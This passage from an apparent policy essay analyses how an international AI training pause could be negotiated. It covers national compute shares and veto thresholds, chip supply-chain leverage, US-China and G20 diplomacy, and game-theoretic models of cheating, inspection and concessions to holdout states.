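Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from a tool released in October 2026 that uses customs records and production data to work out where AI chips went. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. According to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, the American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024,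 then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

No other country comes close. Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute today, measured by the electric power of the chips it owns. It assumes that China will have 15 percent and Europe 5 percent by 2031.

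These figures mostly leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, includes them and estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have access to about 16 percent. ChinaTalk thought at the time that more than a third of China's compute was rented. Without the rented compute, China's share falls to just under 11 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's figure, so the two estimates differ mainly in whether they count rented chips as China's.

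### Thresholds of 80 and 90 percent

If a pause requires countries with 80 percent of the world's compute to join, it can start without up to 20 percent. If it requires 90 percent, it can start without up to 10 percent. The United States has 72 percent, so it could block the pause at either threshold even if every other country joined. Only a threshold of 28 percent or less would remove the American veto, but a pause that started with 72 percent of the world's compute still available would do little to pause AI training.

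China's position depends on the measure:

| What the treaty counts | China's share | Can China block at 80%? | Can China block at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 15% | No | Yes |
| Chips that ended up in the country since 2022 | About 10% | No | Borderline |
| Power of the chips its owners hold | About 11% | No | Yes |
| Chips in the country plus chips rented abroad, early 2026 | About 16% | No | Yes |

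If the threshold is 90 percent, a fraction of a percentage point in China's share decides whether it has a veto. China has no veto at 80 percent on any of these counts, but the last one could be far off. ChinaTalk is confident of its 2.8 million figure only to within an order of magnitude, and a true figure of 4 million would put China's share above 20 percent, which would give it a veto.

States would probably bargain over which measure to use. If the treaty counted rented chips as China's, China would gain weight towards a veto, but the pause would also have to limit those chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total. A government that declared only its legal purchases could secretly train on the smuggled chips, but it would have less weight under the treaty. If China's real share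 were 15 percent and it hid a third of that, its declared share would be a little over 10 percent.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of that compute is in other countries. A data centre in Malaysia could belong to an American company and serve a Chinese one, so Malaysia, the United States and China might each claim or disclaim responsibility for it.

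The shares also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the compute in existence at any time is less than a year old. Kyoto's drafters could use emissions from seven years earlier without much harm, but a table of compute from 2026 would cover only a small part of what existed in 2028. Updating the table would let a country gain a veto by building more compute during the talks. Freezing it at a date before the talks would prevent that, but the weights would no longer match what each country could do.

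All of this assumes that every other country joins. The countries outside the United States and China together hold about 18 percent. If countries with more than 10 of those 18 points stayed out, China could block a pause at an 80 percent threshold too. For example, if countries holding 12 percent refused, the willing states would have 88 percent with China and 78 percent without it. Smaller countries could therefore limit China's formal bargaining power by joining, even though none of them is pivotal alone.

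### Needed by the text or needed by another signatory

With an 80 percent threshold and every other country willing, the treaty could take effect without China, because the remaining states would have 90 percent. But the United States accounts for 72 of those percentage points, and it is unlikely to stop while China continues. If the United States left, the rest would have 18 percent.

A state can therefore be pivotal on paper, because the threshold cannot be met without it, or pivotal in practice, because another state that the threshold requires will not join without it. To find out whether a state is pivotal in practice, one subtracts its own weight, as in the spare-weight test, and also the weight of every state that would stay out because it did, then of any that would stay out because of those. The state is pivotal if the remaining weight falls short of the threshold. China cannot block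 an 80 percent threshold by its own weight, but it easily can once the states that would stay out with it are also subtracted.

The United States is reluctant to pause because it fears pausing alone. President Trump expressed this fear in September 2026, when he said the country had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

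The argument is weaker for a short pause. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it could probably stop for a few months and still be ahead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote a plan for a ten-year pause, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the United States could pause alone for a time and that this might interest China in joining. The ten-year plan needs both countries. China's participation could therefore be necessary for a ten-year pause but not for a six-month one.

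For a ten-year pause, naming China in the treaty as a required party would give it little new bargaining power and would reassure the United States. Naming Brazil or Canada would give them bargaining power they otherwise lack, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to make its own pause depend on them.

The United States and China each need the other, so neither can hold out as the last state to join a bloc that has already settled its terms. Suppose a pause is worth 10 to each, and racing is worth 4 to the United States but only 2 to China because it is behind. A pause then produces a surplus of 14 over racing. With equal bargaining strength each gains 7, so the United States ends up with 11 and China with 9, which means China pays 1. If the pause is worth only 6 to China, because it would lock in second place, the surplus is 10 and each gains 5. The United States then ends up with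 9 and China with 7, so the United States pays 1. Who pays whom depends on whether China thinks it would fall further behind or catch up if the race continued.

When American politicians say that no pause can work without China, they show Beijing how much bargaining power it has. They may also be citing China to justify rejecting a pause they would oppose anyway, and nobody could know whether they were until China offered to sign.

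### The countries that make the chips

Some countries with little AI compute still have leverage, because the AI powers can't expand without these countries' factories. A report that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026 proposes a pause that relies on this leverage. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* ("How a pause in AI development could work"). Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make "inference-only" chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but lack the operations that training needs. Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the older ones.

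A plan that halts chip production would fix a weakness that Gan finds in an ordinary pause. If the stock of training chips keeps growing while everyone complies, a country that later breaks the agreement in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less warning time.

The plan relies on a supply chain with very few companies in it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns, advanced packaging joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory feeds them data fast enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, and the hardwired-pause researchers identify most of these suppliers:

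| Country | What its companies supply | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All EUV machines (ASML) | None; older types of machine print coarser patterns |
| Germany | The mirrors in those machines (Zeiss) | None at present |
| Taiwan | Almost all advanced processors, and most of the packaging (TSMC) | None at comparable scale |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron in the United States; early production in China |
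| Japan | Chipmaking materials | Varies by material |

The evidence is thinnest for Japan. *Global AI Analysis*, an unsigned web page, calls Japan's materials indispensable but gives no figures on how hard they would be to replace.

Most of these countries are irreplaceable to anyone who wants to make chips. But production needs every step in the supply chain, so a government that wants to stop it has to block only one. If the Netherlands refused to restrict its machines, Germany could withhold the mirrors. If Taiwan refused to halt its factories, South Korea and the United States could withhold the memory. Because one supplier can enforce a pause in place of another, each has less power to hold it up than its market share suggests.

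The states in the chip supply chain aren't perfect substitutes, because some could stop production faster than others. Chip factories already own EUV machines, so a ban on new ones would slow them down only over several years. An order to stop production in Taiwan would take effect at once, and a cut in memory supplies from South Korea would take effect as soon as stocks ran out. The pause therefore needs either Taiwan or South Korea for a quick halt, but has more options for a slow one.

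If any one of several countries could act, each might prefer that another do it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The temptation to wait is smaller here than in the earlier example. If TSMC stops making AI chips, the Dutch, German and South Korean suppliers lose orders too, so a country that lets another act saves little and mainly avoids the blame and any retaliation.

Suppliers have more bargaining power if the pause includes replacement chips hardwired for inference only. Making those chips would probably require most of the same links in the supply chain to keep working, so some suppliers could deprive everyone of them by refusing to cooperate. Under a bare halt, suppliers would have little to bargain with, but they would lose a great deal of business and could fairly ask for compensation. Making the replacement chips would let them keep much of that business.

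China regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and opposes its joining treaties as a state. Taiwan entered the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a pause might need a similar formula or a separate arrangement between Taipei and Washington. China would therefore have a say over the form of Taiwan's cooperation.

### Could the suppliers take the place of a superpower's signature?

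If the chip-producing countries could cut off a holdout's supply of chips, the others might not need its consent. They could partly do this to China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

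China does have substitutes, of varying quality. An estimated 26 percent of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, its main foundry, are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, according to CNAS figures quoted in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Its largest memory maker has begun small-scale production of high-bandwidth memory. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the hardwired-pause report, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine with some foreign components. But Heffernan points out that nobody has deployed the Chinese machine of that type announced in 2023, and that ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. China would probably not buy so many foreign machines if it had a good one of its own.

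Cutting off new chips doesn't affect the chips a country already has. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. ChinaTalk estimates that China's stock is equivalent to roughly 2.8 million H100s. Even if each of OpenAI's chips equals several H100s, China has enough for a few training runs of that size, provided it can bring the chips together. Fithian accepts that suppliers could slow a determined superpower a lot, but thinks imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting it to agree.

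The United States depends even more directly on Taiwan's factories. But most of the suppliers also rely on American protection, so they are more likely to use their leverage to help Washington enforce a pause it wants than to help others impose one on it.

The researchers who advocate a hardwired pause warn in Mint that policymakers in the two countries may lack the patience for long cooperation, and that a pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips. China could also respond to a cut-off with rare-earth controls, as it did to American export restrictions in 2025.

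### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States is the country that a pause needs most, and its president doesn't want one. In September, Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). He has not demanded anything in return for changing his mind, so the United States is currently refusing a pause but not engaging in holdup. A verified pause by China would address his worry about losing the race, but not his objection to global regulation.

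Xi Jinping has sounded more open to cooperation than Donald Trump. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that Beijing looks responsible without giving up any AI capability. As long as Washington refuses, China can favour restraint without having to practise it, much as states that have not ratified the nuclear test ban can point to each other.

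The most concrete agreement between the United States and China dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. They have no means of verification or enforcement and don't limit what either country may build. The Tribune adds that the two governments have not defined an incident, so neither knows when to use the channel.

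Such a channel could still help a later pause by giving officials a place to discuss inspection methods. Fithian says each country's wish to pause would depend on its ability to verify that the other had paused, and the dialogue has not covered verification. Chip disputes also remain open. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

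### Twenty-two leaders and the G20

Other governments have asked for more. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Their countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Tribune. The leaders want mandatory testing with outside review and common standards. They also want the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance and call states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

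The call doesn't commit anyone to a pause, and the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain didn't sign it. Without the two AI powers, the United States and China, its supporters hold less than 18 percent of the world's compute, far below any threshold considered here. Germany's chipmaking mirrors give the supporters leverage over one part of the chip supply chain, but they don't have South Korea's memory chips.

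Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since proposed a "Manchester compact" on AI. He said on 30 November that he wanted the G20 countries to sign it when he hosts their summit in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that his principles include control, transparency and independent verification. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said that no reliable evidence showed today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He admitted that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

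The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, and it decides by consensus, so every member would have to agree to the text of a compact. Argentina, which has hardly any AI compute, could block it as easily as the United States. If each member had a 7 percent chance of holding out, the rate found in the earlier treaty cases, the chance of at least one holdout would be 78 percent. The 7 percent rate is probably too high for the G20, because those treaties were binding and G20 declarations are not.

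Consensus also affects what a holdout can win. A member that objects to a declaration usually wants weaker wording, which the others can grant immediately and without spending anything. The United States would be best placed to insist on weaker wording because it is content with no compact. China and India might ask for something else. China has complained that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, denies it access to its most powerful models, and India has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities.

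Non-binding texts that favour light regulation pass easily, as the United States showed in September. All the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which discourage new AI regulators and favour rules for particular sectors. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the principles as non-binding, and their formal adoption was due at the December summit near Miami. Members that had just endorsed them would find it awkward to back a strong compact eleven months later, and the United States could cite them whenever it wanted the Manchester text weakened.

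Britain could work around one dissenter, as the G20 did at its 2017 summit in Hamburg, where the declaration recorded that the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement while the other members called the agreement irreversible. This would work if the dissenter were a minor member or the text were a statement of principles. But a pause agreed without the United States would leave out 72 percent of the compute, and quite possibly China as well. The G20 also doesn't include Taiwan, and the Netherlands belongs only through the European Union.

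A compact could be more useful if it left binding rules to a separate treaty. The G20 would then only have to agree that talks should begin, and the treaty could set a threshold that Argentina couldn't block.

### Laboratories waiting for each other

AI companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In a 30 November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. OpenAI also called for shared rules in its reply. According to the newsletter thezvi, Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

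If AI companies would slow down only once all of them had agreed to, a single company could block the slowdown by refusing, or ask for something in return for agreeing. Anthropic avoided this problem in September by committing to outside monitors without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI said it would follow. But outside monitoring disrupts a company much less than halting training does, so this is weak evidence that a company would halt before its rivals did.

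A laboratory that refuses to pause has far less bargaining power than a state that refuses, because the laboratory's government can pass a law that binds it without its consent. The companies that ask for such laws may gain from them. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to keep competitors out. A smaller laboratory that objected to such rules might fairly complain about their cost.

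## Which concessions an AI pause could survive

Russia's forest allowance weakened the Kyoto Protocol, but the treaty survived. An AI pause may be less able to survive a similar concession, because a holdout is likely to want extra computing power, which it would also need to break the pause. Other concessions, such as shared safety research, would do little harm or even help.

### Why a pause gets harder to guard

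Gan's model of a pause between two countries gives a way to measure the harm. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and plan to pause for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep buying chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles its speed, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year.

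If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. If it waits until month 24, the visible gap between the two countries is the same, but the follower has 16 times as much compute and does its own research four times as fast. Diffusion is no faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half, to 5.74 months, rather than by three-quarters.

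The leader has to discover a restart and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race openly, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts too and both get 1. If the probability of being caught in time is c, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2c, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once c reaches about 32 percent.

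If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Inspection deters cheating only if this chance is at least 32 percent, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the m required. Each country loses 27 × m to inspection and gains 1.5 from the pause, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. At that limit, inspection deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months to catch up.

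The follower's catch-up time is still 7.10 months at month 18, but it drops below 6.89 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a restart, but the inspection would cost the countries more than they gain from the pause. By month 24, each country would be left with 0.7 after paying for inspection, less than the 1 it would get from racing.

Gan stresses that the payoffs and the cost of inspection are illustrative. If inspection costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the pause can't start. The model also assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen level. In the same scenario, a leader that ignored the cheating for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its own research is much faster. The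 dates are therefore not forecasts, but it is plausible that a country can break out faster the more chips it has.

### Compute allowances

Gan doesn't model extra chips as the price of a signature, but the equations allow an inference about it. If the other states let the follower double its chip stock, its own research speeds up by as much as it would after six more months of growth. Every catch-up time in the model then arrives six months early:

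| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Catch-up time with twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 10.25 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 8.61 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 7.10 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.74 months |

With twice the chips and everything else unchanged, the pause would hold until month 12.9 instead of 18.9. With four times the chips it would hold until month 6.9, and with about nine times it would not hold even at the start.

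On these figures, a pause might survive a modest allowance of chips. Around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has roughly the processing speed of an H100 and more memory, so this shipment would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Giving Gan's follower a fifth more compute shortens the pause by a little under two months. This only suggests the scale of the effect, because Gan's follower is not meant to represent China and ChinaTalk's estimate is very uncertain.

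Extra chips are very valuable to a holdout because it can use them to serve customers as well as to train models. But a pause already frees chips for customers. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed spends half its compute on making its models more capable, all of which it could put to other uses once it stopped. A government that says it needs more chips for ordinary business should be able to explain why the freed chips aren't enough.

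The other states can't easily take back chips that are already in the holdout's data centres. They could instead let it buy chips early. If the holdout doubled its stock at once and bought nothing for the next six months, it would end that period with the same number of chips it would have had anyway, so the later part of the pause would be no weaker. They could also put the extra chips in a third country, where inspectors could switch them off.

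Inspectors can count declared chips, but they would struggle to prove there are no others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence technology is designed to help detect diverted chips (Tom's Guide, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). It might help inspectors check an allowance, but China would be reluctant to let an American company track its chips, and the technology wouldn't cover Chinese-made ones.

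A higher training limit for the holdout alone would do more damage than extra chips, because the follower could use it to close the gap openly. If the follower closed half the gap at the start, Gan's equations imply that it would catch up in about 8.5 months instead of 12, and the pause would hold only until a little after month 6. If it closed the whole gap, the leader would have no time to respond before a secret restart put the follower ahead.

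Inspectors could check a training limit fairly well in declared data centres, but nobody could reverse the effects of training that had already happened. A government can delete a model, but its researchers still know how they built it, and outsiders can't confirm that no copy survives.

Finke imagines an agreement that raises everyone's training limit in steps. Instead of a private exemption, the signatories could offer the holdout an earlier increase for everyone. This would preserve the gap better but allow more dangerous models sooner.

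### Older chips and the machines that make them

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US rule on the H200, issued in January 2026, shows that a government can allow limited sales of older chips. Financial Express lists the conditions, including checks on buyers, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Washington could stop further shipments but could not recover chips already delivered.

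China may not want these chips enough to pause for them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, only about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing has its own limits on H200 purchases and is trying to steer Chinese companies towards domestic processors.

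The more advanced Blackwell chips would be a better offer, but Washington still bans their export to China. In a Fox News interview from Shenzhen in November, President Trump said he would allow the sales in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something newer (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). On 29 November, Kommersant quoted him as telling journalists that China should not have access to Blackwell. The two statements are compatible if he meant that China shouldn't have the chips yet, but Beijing can't rely much on either. His term ends in January 2029, so a successor might have to keep a promise to allow sales in three years.

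Congress may also limit the president's options. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip-control bills into the annual defence package. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The package still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

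If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a batch of Blackwells that makes up 1 percent of it today would make up about 0.1 percent in two years. Such a batch would hardly matter in a race, but it could matter much more in a pause, because the frontier stays fixed and a secret programme needs no more compute to reach it than before. Signatories therefore shouldn't assume that a chip is safe to sell because newer ones exist.

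Another of the three bills, the Match Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits would probably be "a pretty big red line for China", so a promise to keep selling the equipment might be worth more to Beijing than the chips. It would also be more dangerous, because a machine keeps adding to the stock of chips for years after it is delivered. The suppliers could withhold spare parts and servicing, but this would stop production only gradually.

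### Access to models and safety research

A holdout could get the economic benefits of AI without training frontier models, by using existing ones on the developer's servers. The developer could limit the holdout's usage, watch for abuse, and cut off access immediately if the holdout broke the pause. This could be worth a great deal in software, science and medicine to a country that now lacks access to the best models. China, for example, complains that it has no access to Anthropic's.

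The main risk is that the holdout trains its own models on the answers, which would speed up diffusion. Gan calculates that a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time, so a 10 percent increase should shorten it by about as much. This copying is hard to detect if the requests come through many ordinary accounts. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be far worse, because the holdout would have the leader's model immediately and could never be made to give it back.

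Rented computing power falls between these two options. Under a pause, the United States could relax its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, but only for inspected data centres. Most AI chips can train models as well as run them, so the operator would have to watch for signs of training, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks. But the operator could cut off the customer without recovering any hardware.

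Shared safety research is the only technical concession in Gan's model that makes a pause last longer. If both countries agree to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors check that they do, the risk of catastrophe from a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent in the model. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the bargaining example, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The pause then holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised inspection costs by more than 27 percent.

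Sharing results could help a weaker country meet such a commitment. Nobody could take the results back, but the signatories would want the holdout to keep them anyway. Gan assumes, however, that safety research doesn't make models more capable. That isn't always true, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. And a government that thinks the dangers are remote won't give up much for help in reducing them.

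### Security guarantees

A holdout may fear that its rivals will secretly restart AI development or attack it. The rivals can promise to do neither, but the promise is worth little unless the holdout can anticipate a breach or respond to one.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START, gave the United States and the Soviet Union some assurance of this kind. They agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, exchange data, admit inspectors, and not interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment that divided verification into collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The assurance was believable without much trust because neither side could quickly and secretly build enough missiles to matter, and both kept thousands of warheads.

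The treaty also had a holdout, Ukraine, which had inherited part of the arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia would not let START take effect until Ukraine agreed to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine asked for and received compensation and security assurances. START entered into force on 5 December 1994, the same day Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. But the memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, long after Ukraine had handed over the weapons that gave it bargaining power.

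A similar assurance in an AI pause would need early warning and the means to respond. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws, partly because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. This gives the other states time to prepare when one leaves openly. They rely on inspectors and their own ability to resume training to protect them against a secret restart. In Gan's model, the pause holds only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to resume, and only until month 10.9 if it needs two. The signatories should therefore be wary of a holdout that asks them to dismantle their training clusters as a sign of good faith.

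They also have to be willing to resume. When Gan assumes an 80 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so no amount of inspection deters cheating at first. The threat to resume becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing safe enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow strikes on data centres in some circumstances, so a promise not to attack could matter to any state that fears one. The promise would barely weaken the pause if it applied only while inspectors found the state in compliance, but it would remove the strongest penalty if it applied even when the state was cheating. A smaller holdout might instead want a powerful state to promise to defend it. This wouldn't weaken the limits on AI, but it could draw the powerful state into a war, and the holdout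 couldn't be sure that state would help until a war began.

### How delay changes the price

Laboratories keep training models while governments negotiate, so delay helps a state that is catching up and can hurt one that is ahead. In an earlier example, a pause was worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, while racing was worth 4 and 2. With equal bargaining strength, the United States paid China 1, and they ended up with 9 and 7.

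Suppose the talks continue until China has caught up. The pause is now worth 8 to each country and racing is worth 3 to each, so they would agree to pause without a payment. The payment to China has fallen from 1 to zero, but waiting has still made China better off, because the pause no longer locks it into second place. Suppose instead that the United States had pulled further ahead, so that the pause was worth 11 to the United States and 5 to China, and racing was worth 5 and 1. The United States would still have paid 1, but it would have ended up with 10 and China with 6.

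It isn't clear which of these is happening. The American share of newly installed compute has risen since 2024, while Chinese models remain only about seven months behind. Each government could think that waiting helps it, and then neither would hurry.

Both also lose from delay if dangerous AI gets closer in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger of an 18-month race comes in its last three months. A few months of haggling would lose little of the pause's benefit early in the race but could lose most of it near the end.

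A deadline would discourage waiting, but the holdout may expect the others to extend it, since they would rather have a late pause than none. A deadline that the negotiators can't move, such as an election or the end of a president's term, is more convincing. An offer can also lose value on its own. At the current growth rate, a fixed number of chips loses more than two-thirds of its share of the world's compute in a year, so a holdout that wants them for commercial use has a reason to accept soon. The signatories would have to resist adding more chips to make up the difference.

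The states could also agree to an interim freeze, in which all of them, including the holdout, stop training for a few months while they negotiate. No state would then get ahead by stalling. Finke suggests a fixed time limit until states can agree on better conditions, but warns that developers who expect the pause to lapse would use the time to prepare for faster work afterwards. The holdout could demand concessions for joining the freeze too, though probably smaller ones, since it would be giving up only a few months of training. If chip purchases continued, a six-month freeze in Gan's model would use up six of the 18.9 months for which the pause can hold, so an interim freeze should cover chip deliveries as well.

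Governments could also limit stalling by agreeing in advance on when to slow or pause work. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that they choose warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. A holdout could still bargain over the thresholds for these signs, but it would have to do so before anyone knew who would be ahead when they were reached.

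### Ranking the concessions

The table ranks the concessions from least to most damaging to the pause.

| Rank | Concession | Can the others reverse it? | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared safety research | No, but they wouldn't need to | Fairly well |
| 2 | Promise not to attack a state that complies | Yes, if it cheats | Yes, if inspectors have access |
| 3 | Use of existing models on the developer's servers | Yes, at once | Mostly, though copying is hard to detect |
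| 4 | Rented computing power in inspected data centres | Yes, at once | Yes, if the operator watches for training |
| 5 | More chips in the holdout's own data centres | Only with its consent | Only for declared chips |
| 6 | Chipmaking equipment | Only slowly | Less well as production grows |
| 7 | Higher training limit for the holdout alone | No | Yes, in declared data centres |
| 8 | Promise not to respond to cheating | Perhaps too late | Yes, but this doesn't help |

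Safety research ranks first because it can make the pause last longer. Access to models and rented computing power rank above chips because the signatories can cut them off when they find a violation. If the chips are in the holdout's own data centres, the signatories can respond only by resuming AI development or using force. This order assumes concessions of similar size, since ten thousand extra chips at home may be less dangerous than a million rented ones.

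A concession on the training limit ranks below one on chipmaking equipment because it would damage the pause immediately, while new factories would take years to produce a large stock of chips. If the pause is meant to last ten years or more, the equipment concession could do more damage. A promise not to respond to cheating ranks last because inspections deter nobody if the other states have agreed to ignore the findings.

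The signatories would prefer to offer concessions from the top of the table, but a holdout may want those from the bottom. China's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it cares more about making its own chips than about buying American ones. If so, China might have little interest in the chips Washington could most safely sell, and ask for chipmaking machines instead.
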